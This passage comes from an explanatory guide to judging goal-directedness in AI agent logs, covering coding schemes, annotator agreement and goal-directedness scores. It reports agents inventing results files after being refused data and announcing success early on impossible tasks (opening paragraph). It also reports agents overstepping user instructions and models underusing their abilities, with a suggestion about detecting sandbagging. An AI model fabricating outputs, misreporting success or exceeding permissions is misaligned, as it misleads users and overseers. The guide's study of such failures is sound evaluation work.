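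Agents also stop in ways that look like success. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service set up to refuse access. With Qwen3-32B, the agent reported the problem in half of its runs. In the other half it wrote a results file, which it must have made up because it never received the data. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it made an average of 7.7 requests and invented results in a third of its runs. When the harness added a note that retrying couldn't help, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes similar behaviour on tasks that can't be done, including inventing buttons, skipping the impossible step and announcing success early. If a run ends soon after an obstacle, the analyst should check whether the agent got past it, reported it or covered it up.

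To rerun the museum agent, the analyst restores it to the moment when the contact form failed. In some reruns, the club's newsletter still contains the secretary's address. In the others, it contains a notice that the club has closed. If the address is there, a strategic agent should write to the secretary. If the club has closed, the agent should drop it and, since the goal is open-ended, work on another route, such as the other two railway clubs. An agent that looks for a different contact at the closed club is persisting with a route that can no longer help it reach the goal.

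Agents can also persist beyond what the user permitted, and this may remain an ambiguous sign. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had overstepped their instructions, and said this could be "benign" over-persistence.

### Resource gathering

A resource is anything the agent can use later, such as money, access to an account or information. Gathering counts as strategy if the agent later uses the resource to pursue the goal, or if how much it gathers depends on how much it needs. Alternatively, the agent may collect whatever it comes across, perhaps because doing so was usually useful in training.

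The analyst can record which resources the agent gathered, how much it used and for what, and what remained. Suppose the museum agent asks for a mailing list, a budget of £200 and the password to the museum's social media page. It writes to people on the list and spends the money on posters, but never uses the password. Its use of the list and the money is good evidence of strategy. The password could be a sensible reserve in case the posters fail, so it helps to check whether the agent asks for less when the task needs less. In the vending-machine runs discussed later, the resources to track are stock and cash.

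Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small, clear test of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, running on the small OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid, including all the walls, and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. Its instructions were to use as few steps as possible.

They first measured how the difficulty of a grid affected the agent's moves. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no internal walls to dense mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each, stopping a run if the agent had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per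 cent without walls to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. An agent can therefore make many bad moves in a hard grid even if it does very well at the same goal in an easy one.

Arghal and colleagues next changed the grids without changing their difficulty. They mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. An agent with a fixed preference for going right and down would do worse on some of these versions. Across 300 pairs of original and changed grids, they found no significant difference in success or accuracy. A goal-directed agent should perform equally well when only irrelevant details change, so this test complements a devaluation test, which checks whether behaviour changes when something relevant to the goal does.

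The experiments with keys varied whether the key was useful. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and a key opened the door. In a second, the experimenters removed the door and left the key. A third had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them.

| Grid | Use of the key | Runs in which the agent took it | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | Needed | 100% | 100% |
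| Key, no door | None | 17.0% | 98.9% |
| Two equal paths, key on one | None | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Removing the door cut key pickups from 100 to 17 per cent, so most of them depended on whether the agent needed the key. Nobody could have known this from the first grid's logs alone, because an agent that picks up every key would also have scored 100 per cent.

The remaining 17 per cent is evidence for the rival explanation. In the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the moves that left the shortest route went towards the key. In the two-path grid, taking the key didn't lengthen the route, so a pickup there isn't a mistake. An agent indifferent to the key and to the two paths would have taken it about half the time. The excess over half is probably due to attraction to the key, although a preference for one side of the grid could have contributed. The agent reached the goal slightly less often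 in grids with the key (71.4 per cent) than in matching grids without it (75.5 per cent).

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained keys and doors for all of these grids and included the line "You must pick up the key before you can open the door". Calling the useless object a pebble and leaving the line about keys out of the prompt would help separate these explanations.

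### What the internal probes found

An agent can make a wrong move because its model represents the grid incorrectly. To examine this, Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to recover the contents of every square from the numbers the model computes internally.

The best probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. It usually located the agent and the goal to within two squares, but was poor at finding walls. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the recovered map and found that, on average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on it. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

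That last figure is probably too high. In a fairly open grid, two of the four possible moves often reach the goal equally fast, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The agent's moves also matched the true grid better than the recovered map, so the probe had missed information the model was using.

The probes also detected traces of a plan. Before the model reasoned in text, a probe could predict its next move 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy was 66.5 per cent, but the map of the grid had become harder to recover. Probes predicted all five of the next moves correctly about 7 per cent of the time at best, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing. The model seems to hold some information about later moves and to focus on the next one as it reasons.

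A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues therefore copied in internal activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Copying it into a single layer, one of the model's successive stages of computation, never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying it into all layers at once always did. The copied activity clearly affects the move, but the experiment doesn't show that the part the probes read is responsible.

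These findings apply to grids that the agent could see in full. When Arghal and colleagues hid the squares it hadn't yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. It reasoned about its current position and neglected what it had already done. Most real agents also see only part of their surroundings, so an agent that backtracks in its logs may still be pursuing the goal but have lost track of what it has done.

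### Action profiles over time

When an agent sees only part of its surroundings, it has to use resources to get information. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested this in a grid game. The agent had to collect three keys and open a door while seeing only a 5-by-5 window, which sometimes contained errors. It could scan to see further for one step, measure to reveal hidden squares nearby, or interact with the object in front of it. Each of these actions used energy.

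Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had five models play 50 games on each of three grid sizes and plotted how often each action occurred at each step. Four models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first steps and then mostly moved, a pattern the researchers call "sense-then-act". The fifth, Qwen3-235B without its reasoning mode, spent its early steps interacting with objects with unknown effects and used up most of its energy. It won 2 per cent of games on the smallest grid and none on the others.

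A profile like this is easy to compute from any log, but it has other explanations. A model may look around first whatever the task, and scanning would also decline if the agent ran short of energy. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's second set of profiles is more useful because it lines the games up by the number of keys collected. Agents scanned and measured more when they had no keys and less as they collected them. Several models interacted much more often immediately after getting the third key, when they could open the door, and a decline over time can't easily explain that rise.

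The strongest evidence comes from varying the need for measurement directly. In a separate set of games, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched off the other complications and changed only the share of hidden squares. GPT-5 mini's average use of measurement rose steadily with that share, from zero to 2.6 times per game. The zero is uninformative because the game offered measurement only when there were hidden squares, but the rise above it is what we would expect from an agent that measures according to need. With only five games at each setting, the exact slope is uncertain.

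GPT-5 mini did the most scanning and measuring early in the main games and took the fewest steps in the games it won. Yet it won only 34 per cent of games on the smallest grid, compared with 50 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent could gather information as needed and still lose, so the analyst should judge whether the gathering matched the agent's needs separately from whether the run succeeded.

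## Coding runs with human and model annotators

One careful reader can apply these tests to a single log, but finding out how often an agent adapts or loops requires labelling hundreds of obstacle episodes. The labels are of little use unless a second reader would mostly assign the same ones. Researchers write a coding scheme, a set of categories and decision rules for labelling parts of a log, and measure how closely annotators agree when using it.

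### Building a coding scheme

Annotators have to agree on the unit before they can agree on labels. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected reports of agent failures from research papers and from GitHub, where developers post bugs and proposed fixes. One GitHub thread may describe several faults, or the same fault several times, so a language model split each thread into single faults and the researchers checked the splits. The model hadn't seen the failure categories, so they couldn't influence how it split the threads. The 467 threads with usable evidence yielded 1,196 failure episodes.

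The unit for judging strategy is the obstacle episode. Episodes from one run share a model, a goal and a history, so 50 episodes from five runs are weaker evidence than 50 episodes from 50 runs. Li and colleagues had this problem with faults from the same project, so they resampled whole papers and projects instead of single faults when they calculated margins of error.

Each category then needs a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and an example. Li and colleagues merged labels that named the same mechanism and split a label if similar-looking failures had different causes, warning signs or remedies. For example, an agent that keeps retrying a failed call and ignores the error has a fault in self-regulation. If the agent sends a valid request and the outside service is down, the fault is external, although the two logs may look alike. After every change to the scheme, the researchers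 recoded the earlier records.

Annotators tend to agree poorly when they use the first draft of a coding scheme. Li and colleagues' pilot reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gao and colleagues also started with low agreement on Act-ONOMY, their scheme for labelling agents' actions. Two of them labelled 15 sentences and reached a kappa of 0.53 for broad actions and 0.48 for finer sub-actions. They discussed the disagreements for about an hour and a half, wrote explicit boundary rules, and reached 0.87 and 0.72 on 20 new sentences. Testing on new sentences matters because people remember the cases they have argued about. With only 20 sentences, though, one more disagreement would have lowered kappa by roughly 0.06.

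After the pilot, two annotators code the same episodes independently, and the analyst calculates their agreement. The annotators adjudicate only after this calculation, settling on one final label for each disagreement. Agreement after discussion is nearly always high, so it is poor evidence that the rules are clear.

### A codebook for obstacle episodes

The codebook below is a new synthesis, not a published scheme, and nobody has measured its reliability. Annotators give one code to each response the model makes to a failed attempt.

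| Code | Use it when | Don't use it when |
|---|---|---|
| Same means repeated | The model tries the failed route again, in the same words or new ones | The harness sent the repeat, or the new version corrects the reported fault |
| New means informed by feedback | The change corrects or avoids something that the feedback revealed | The harness named the change, or the only sign of a link is that it worked |
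| New means unrelated to feedback | The route changes, but nothing in the feedback points to that change | The feedback is missing from the log |
| Justified stop | The model stops, has good reason to expect further attempts to fail or do harm, and reports the failure | A step limit ended the run, or the model claimed success |
| Abandonment | The model drops the goal then in force while it can still see a plausible route | It returns to the obstacle later |
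| Unclear | Part of the record is missing, or two codes fit equally well | Only the model's motive is unknown |

Annotators also note whether earlier feedback had shown that repeating an action would not work. Without that note, one sensible retry after "server busy" would count as looping. An episode is strategic if, by the earlier criteria for adaptation and persistence, it contains at least one new means informed by feedback or one justified stop. Long episodes have more chances to qualify, so the analyst should also report the share of all responses that received each code.

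In the calendar episode, an annotator would code shrinking the picture as a new means informed by feedback. The annotator would code resubmitting the old file as a repeat and note that the summary had named that file. Finding and submitting the smaller copy would again be coded as informed by feedback.

In a pilot, annotators would probably disagree about when an agent has abandoned a goal. Suppose one railway club's contact form fails and the agent writes to a different club. If its goal at that point was to reach railway clubs in general, it has found a new means, but if the goal was to reach the first club, it has abandoned that goal. Annotators should therefore agree on the goal of each episode before they code anything else.

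Gao and colleagues describe two real runs that are useful for testing these codes. Both agents were fixing bugs in Django, a toolkit for building websites, and neither could run its intended tests. One wrote that it couldn't run a Django server and submitted its fix untested. The other couldn't start the tests because a file was missing, so it built a small stand-in for the relevant part of Django and tested the fix on that. Building the stand-in counts as a new means informed by feedback. Submitting without a test counts as abandonment if a stand-in was possible there too. The codes distinguish the two runs, which a success rate would treat as equal because neither agent fixed its bug.

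### Calculating agreement

Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 episodes is strategic.

| | Second: strategic | Second: not strategic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: strategic | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| First: not strategic | 7 | 70 | 77 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

They agree on 85 episodes, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. The next step is to work out how often they would agree if each assigned the same number of labels at random. Both would say "strategic" with probability 0.23 × 0.22, and both would say "not strategic" with probability 0.77 × 0.78. The sum is the chance agreement $p_e$, about 0.65. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators filled:

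$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.65}{1-0.65}\approx 0.57$$

The raw agreement of 85 per cent is misleading because strategy is rare in this sample. An annotator who labelled every episode "not strategic" would agree with the first annotator 77 per cent of the time, with a kappa of zero. Most of the real annotators' agreement likewise comes from the 70 easy cases that neither called strategic. They agreed on only half of the 30 episodes that at least one of them called strategic.

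In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of the behaviour of 80 models, a person and a model annotator each marked which of 56 steps contained reflection. The person marked six steps and the model marked two, and the published figures imply that they had no step in common. Their raw agreement was still 86 per cent, but kappa was −0.06, slightly worse than chance.

Kappa depends on the share of strategic episodes in the sample, so values from samples with different shares aren't directly comparable. If half of the 100 episodes had been strategic, the same 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70 instead of 0.57. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.57 is roughly 0.37 to 0.77. An analyst should publish the whole two-by-two table so that readers can see where the disagreements are.

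### Schemes that label failures

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 kinds of failure in systems where several agents work together. Li and colleagues summarise its three groups as faults in specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verification or stopping. MAST's developers drew the categories from experts' reading of run logs. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 runs, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.88, and a language model applied the scheme to more runs.

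Of MAST's 14 categories, step repetition and task derailment matter most here, because step repetition is close to looping and task derailment is close to drift. The absence of both is, on its own, weak evidence of strategy. MAST's categories cover only failures, so it has no label for an agent that met an obstacle and found a way around it.

Li and colleagues' broader taxonomy, published in October 2026, sorts failures into 65 types and records who or what was responsible, the stage at which the fault arose, and the ability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. When a second person coded 150 of the GitHub episodes without seeing the original labels, kappa was 0.65 for the type of failure and 0.71 for responsibility.

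Responsibility is the most useful part for someone reading logs. Nearly two-thirds of the GitHub episodes arose while an agent was acting, such as by calling a tool or running code. Of those 771 episodes, 61 per cent had causes outside the agent. Many failed tool calls in a log may therefore come from a broken service, and the evidence about the agent is what it did after them.

The frequencies are a poor guide to what agents get wrong. Planning failures made up 8.1 per cent of the records from papers and 0.7 per cent of those from GitHub. Li and colleagues caution that the difference may reflect which failures are visible in each source. Developers readily notice and report a failed call, but a mediocre plan may never produce an error message.

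They also froze the taxonomy and applied it to 69 failures from later studies, 68 of which fitted an existing type. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because some types are general categories for failures that nobody can classify more precisely.

Deciding whether one coding scheme can express what another records takes judgement. Li and colleagues used two methods to check 50 sampled episodes for failures that MAST has no category for. They found no MAST counterpart for 33 episodes when they compared the two schemes type by type. When they read the same episodes one at a time, they judged that MAST couldn't express 39. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 episodes, a kappa of only about 0.32.

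### Finding the step that decided a failure

Some researchers look for the single error that sank a run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it by an imagined correction. Take a failed run, replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, and let the later steps follow from it. If the run would now succeed, the error at step $t$ was decisive. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts:

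$$t^*=\min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ turns failure into success}\}$$

The Who&When dataset is the older collection of 184 failed runs mentioned earlier, which came from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The job took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

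Chen and colleagues use a different rule for the runs they recorded in full. Under it, an early mistake isn't decisive if a later part of the system has the job of catching it and still could. Suppose one agent puts the wrong date on the museum's poster and a checking agent approves it. The decisive error is the wrong date under Zhang and colleagues' rule and the approval under Chen and colleagues' rule. Each answer is correct under its own definition, so accuracy figures from the two datasets aren't comparable.

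Chen and colleagues' annotators disagreed fairly often, even with a settled rule. Before any discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two annotators, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

Models were much worse at finding the right step than at naming the right agent or component. On Who&When, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. With Chen and colleagues' fuller records, an annotating agent named the right component in 65.9 per cent of runs and the right step in 30 per cent. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3 per cent. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

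*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes a more recent approach, AgenTracer, which trains a small model on labelled runs. The labels come from replaying runs with changes and from inserting faults. Inserted faults can also test an annotator, because their positions are known. For example, an analyst could splice a repeated failing call into a clean log and check whether the annotator finds it, though artificial loops are probably easier to spot than natural ones.

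The decisive step is a good place to start reading a log, but it doesn't show whether the agent was strategic, because an agent can make one fatal error early and then respond sensibly to every obstacle it notices.

### Labelling every action

Act-ONOMY is a taxonomy for labelling what an agent does, whether or not the run fails. It has ten broad actions: grounding (exchanges with users, tools and surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. These divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. Gao and colleagues developed it from 565 sentences in 20 papers about agents. They acknowledge that such papers may emphasise what agents are designed to do and omit low-level behaviour that appears only in logs.

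None of the ten actions corresponds to looping or to strategy. The closest labels to strategy are two of the most specific planning categories, one for switching to a fallback and one for replanning in response to feedback. Counts of the broad actions are less informative. In Gao and colleagues' samples, executing made up 29.5 per cent of one coding agent's labels and 17.3 per cent of another's. But an agent that plans, acts and evaluates ten times would have the same counts whether it tried ten informed approaches or repeated one.

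The order of the labels is more revealing. In the Django run that ended without a test, the labels show the agent recognising that it should check the fix, then that it couldn't, and submitting anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for the last two steps in 32 other runs and found them in four of 16 failures and one of 16 successes. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues applied Act-ONOMY on a much larger scale. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to annotate all 947,383 steps of the 27,803 runs they had kept. With each step, they also gave the model the eight previous steps and the current observation. The model copied out up to three short quotes per step and labeled each with an action and a sub-action. From these labels and a separate analysis of word use, they calculated 318 features of each run, such as how often planning follows evaluation. They kept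 the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

Before comparing models, they corrected each feature for the run's task and harness:

$$y_{\text{adjusted}}=y-(\alpha_{\text{task}}+\beta_{\text{harness}})+\bar{c}$$

Here $y$ is the measured value, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the estimated effects of the task and the harness, and $\bar{c}$ is the average of their sum over all runs. Adding $\bar{c}$ keeps the overall mean unchanged. Suppose planning makes up 30 per cent of the labels in a run, the harness typically adds 12 percentage points, the task subtracts 3, and the average combined effect is 4. The adjusted value is then 30 − (12 − 3) + 4, or 25 per cent.

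Zhao and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with a statistical model that also has a term for each language model. Without that term, a harness used mainly with a model that plans a lot would appear to cause the planning, and the correction would remove a real difference. They also dropped harnesses that had run only one model, because one model is not enough to separate the harness's effect from the model's.

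Because this correction works on averages, it cannot identify which plans in a particular run came from the harness. It also assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount, so it would not account for a harness that makes one model plan and has no effect on another.

One of the resulting traits, "planful", measures how regularly a model states plans. A planful model writes what it will do next at almost every step, while a model with a low score may plan once and then run a long batch of commands. The second pattern can be just as strategic if the plan was good and the agent revises it when something fails. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average, possibly in part because OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of most of its models, so any plans in the hidden part would be missing from the logs.

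Models that stated more plans succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.38. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but the correlation is weak evidence for this because newer models were more planful and are generally more capable for many other reasons.

### How far to trust a model annotator

Published agreement figures for Act-ONOMY vary widely, mostly because the annotators had different tasks. The table gives kappa for actions and, where available, for sub-actions.

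| Source | Material | Annotators | Actions | Sub-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 20 sentences from papers | Two people | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Gao and colleagues | 90 quotes from run logs | Two people | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Gao and colleagues | 36 quotes | One person with each of three models | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Gao and colleagues | 523 quotes from run logs | Three models, in pairs | 0.69–0.85 | 0.64–0.80 |
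| Zhao and colleagues | 56 steps from run logs | One person and one model | 0.30 (planning alone: 0.22) | – |

Quotes from logs are harder to sort than sentences from papers, which describe an agent's actions tidily enough that two people can usually sort them. People agreed well on the ten actions but poorly on sub-actions, and their kappa fell to 0.27 on the finest categories. An analyst who relies on a fine distinction such as "replanning in response to feedback" can therefore expect low agreement even between human annotators.

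Zhao and colleagues' check was even harder because each annotator also had to choose which words to label. The person found planning in 11 of the 56 steps and the model found it in 22. A kappa of 0.22 implies that both found it in only seven of the same steps. The person also marked 13 steps as using memory, a label the model never used. A weaker model may explain part of the gap, since Gao and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The check included only one person and 56 steps, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from model error.

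Models agreed with one another on sub-actions more than two people did. This is weaker evidence that their labels are right than it may seem, because similar training could give the models similar blind spots and the comparison included only quotes that all three had picked out. Human labels can also lose their independence if annotators see a model's suggestions first. Li and colleagues used a model to propose labels, and the kappa for the GitHub failures was 0.81 between their main annotator and a model, compared with 0.65 between two people on a sample of those failures.

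Some conclusions can hold even when many labels are wrong. When Gao and colleagues ranked the ten actions by frequency for each of three agents, the three annotator models produced very similar rankings, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. Errors that are about equally common in every agent's logs largely cancel out in such comparisons, but they don't cancel out when judging a single episode.

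An analyst can also correct a total for known errors. If the person's labels are right, the model in Zhao and colleagues' check found 64 per cent of the true planning steps (7 of 11) and wrongly marked 33 per cent of the others (15 of 45). Suppose it then marks planning in 40 per cent of the steps in a new set of runs. The estimated true share is

$$\frac{\text{share marked}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{hit rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}=\frac{0.40-0.33}{0.64-0.33}\approx 0.22$$

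The raw count would have overstated the amount of planning by nearly a factor of two. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, and with 11 true cases the real hit rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 85 per cent. The human-coded sample has to contain enough examples of the rare codes, which usually requires coding several hundred episodes or deliberately adding likely examples and reweighting afterwards.

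For the obstacle codebook, the model annotator should receive exactly what the human annotators receive: the goal in force at that point, the inputs, the feedback and the response. It should quote the feedback and the part of the response that uses it, so that a person can check the link quickly. Neither kind of annotator should know how the run ended, because a lucky change can look informed once the annotator knows that it worked. Such information does help in tracing a failure. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models found the decisive step more often when they had the correct answer to the task (30.3 against 26.1 per cent).

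## Scoring goal-directedness

Counts of codes describe what an agent did in each episode. Several groups of researchers have tried to give an agent a single number for its goal-directedness, but they disagree about what the number should measure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats a precise, measurable definition of an AI system's goals as an open problem for mathematicians. The measures below define goal-directedness differently, so their scores aren't comparable.

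Success alone is a poor measure of goal-directedness. Net worth, the score in the vending-machine runs discussed later, depends on ability and luck as well as effort. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn deliberately counted competence as part of goal-directedness in *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, a 2024 forerunner of the work on goal drift. Their reason was that an incompetent agent with a bad goal can do less harm. That makes sense for judging danger, but it doesn't help someone reading a log tell whether the agent was trying, because a weak agent can try hard and fail.

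### How fully an agent uses its abilities

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average return, or total reward, on the task. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is what the agent earned, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what it would earn by choosing at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what it would earn by making full use of its abilities.

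Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and its return is the tower's height in centimetres. Random pairs average 15, full use of the agent's abilities would average 18, and the agent's towers average 17.1:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{17.1-15}{18-15}=\frac{2.1}{3}=0.7$$

A score of 1 means full use of the agent's abilities, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's abilities. The formula doesn't include the best possible tower, so an agent that is bad at measuring can still score 1.

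Without the random return subtracted, an agent with hardly any goal-directedness would have scored about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the 2024 business simulation, because only an agent that deliberately made the worst choices could score 0.

$R_{\text{full}}$ is the hardest quantity to estimate. Everitt and colleagues do it by testing the agent on parts of the task separately. For the two-block tower, the procedure is:

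1. Ask the agent only for the height of one block. It can measure as often as it likes, but every reading contains random error. Record how far its final estimate is from the truth, and repeat.
2. Take a set of blocks from the tower task and add one of the recorded errors to each true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and add up their true heights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (the researchers used 10,000 simulations) and average the results.

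The average is the height the agent would reach if it measured every block as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task. For harder tasks, the simulation also accounts for how many arrangements of blocks the agent can think of and how accurately it evaluates, selects and builds them.

The method assumes that agents make a full effort on the small tasks. If an agent is careless there too, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. The agent also has to understand how the parts fit together, or bad planning will lower its score as if it were lack of effort. The researchers judged from the logs that the models nearly always understood this, although they needed a nudge on three of the four tasks to consider more than their first arrangement.

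A finished log supplies only the actual return. To get the other quantities the score needs, an analyst must have access to the same agent and a formula that predicts success on the whole task from skill at its parts. Nobody has such a formula for the task "get more people to come to the museum's Saturday talks".

### The block-building experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. Besides the tall tower task, the agents had to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height. In another version they also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with blocks of unknown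 height.

Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then continued without doing so. It could take unlimited extra measurements, so this is fairly good evidence that the agent did less than it could.

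The larger tasks also involved longer contexts, which might have made the models worse at measuring. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the larger task, so context length wasn't the whole explanation. Training may also have taught the models to finish promptly. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score would then reflect a compromise between that goal and finishing promptly.

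The prompt also had some effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when its instructions included "Really go for it" and worse ones when they said its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouragement, it fell well short of fully using its capabilities.

In a separate test, the agent had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell when it reached a preset height. The agent could then give up or rebuild. Apart from the Gemini models, the models ranked the same on this test as on the main score. An agent that keeps rebuilding regardless of why the tower fell would also do well, so a better test would vary the cause, such as a gust of wind or a table that can't support more than eight blocks.

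The researchers also counted how many measurements each model took when its only task was to estimate a height. They acknowledge that this count has a serious drawback. Language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count can't distinguish deliberate from habitual behaviour. They therefore reported medians. If five runs contain 4, 5, 5, 6 and 80 measurements, the mean is 20 but the median is 5. Ranking the models by median gave much the same order as the main score, with one exception. The means showed much less of a pattern.

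A median limits the influence of a few loops without identifying them, but it fails if most runs loop. The researchers also excluded runs that didn't finish within a step limit, usually about 100. That probably removed some of the worst loops, so the published scores are a poor guide to how agents behave when stuck.

The scores are out of date because much stronger models have replaced all eight. Thomas Kwa argued in *GDM paper*, a short online commentary, that the test was already close to its ceiling in 2025. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 per cent and GPT-4 over 70, which left little room to show whether later models were more goal-directed. He also objected that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts and whose results follow mathematically from those parts. He thought it could still be useful for detecting models that hold back during tests.

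One respondent agreed about the ceiling, but asked how the tall-tower task could have a score when it seemed to have only one subtask. The score comes from a simulation that applies that subtask to every block and then compares the estimates. The original paper concedes the limitation about clean division, but argues that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, since the models ranked similarly across the paper's tasks. However, all of those tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

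### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a goal improves prediction.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes nothing gives each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, but gets it only fairly reliably, gives 0.8 to the direction of the cheese and 0.2 to the other. MEG is the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two observers gave to what the mouse did:

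$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

In a single decision like this one, the predicted probability of action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$, where $U(a)$ is how much the action is expected to contribute to the goal and $\beta$ is how reliably the agent pursues it. The calculation uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the behaviour best, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed. "Maximum entropy" means that, among all ways of behaving with the same average success, the prediction uses the most random one. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and level of success. Scores add up over decisions, so a long run can score higher than a short one just because it contains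 more choices.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because more ways of behaving would then have succeeded. Success at an easy goal is therefore weak evidence that an agent was pursuing it. For example, a full museum is weak evidence that the agent was trying to fill it if a railway anniversary would have drawn the crowd anyway.

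An analyst can get the agent's choices from an existing log, or better, from a set of logs. But to calculate what a goal-seeking agent would have chosen, the analyst also has to know what the other options would have led to, and a log contains only the results of the actions the agent took. MacDermott and colleagues therefore need to be able to run other behaviour in the same environment. For the museum agent, that would require a realistic simulation of the town.

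### Why a steady loop can score highly

Suppose the museum agent has four options at each of ten steps: resend a broken contact form, write to a school, put up a notice or email a club. It resends the form all ten times. The goal that best fits this behaviour is "submit this form as often as possible". That goal predicts every action perfectly, so the loop gets the highest possible MEG score, $10\ln 4$, or about 13.9.

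MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent which always does the same thing in the same situation has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions. Scoring a language model on how well it produces the text it produces would therefore be pointless.

They suggest excluding the agent's actions from its possible goals, or penalising complicated goals. Neither fully solves the problem for loops. "Submit this form" is a very simple goal, so the penalty would hardly affect it. The club's server may also keep a count of submissions, which is a fact about the world and so could still be included as a possible goal. It is safer to write down the user's goal before reading the log and score the agent only against that.

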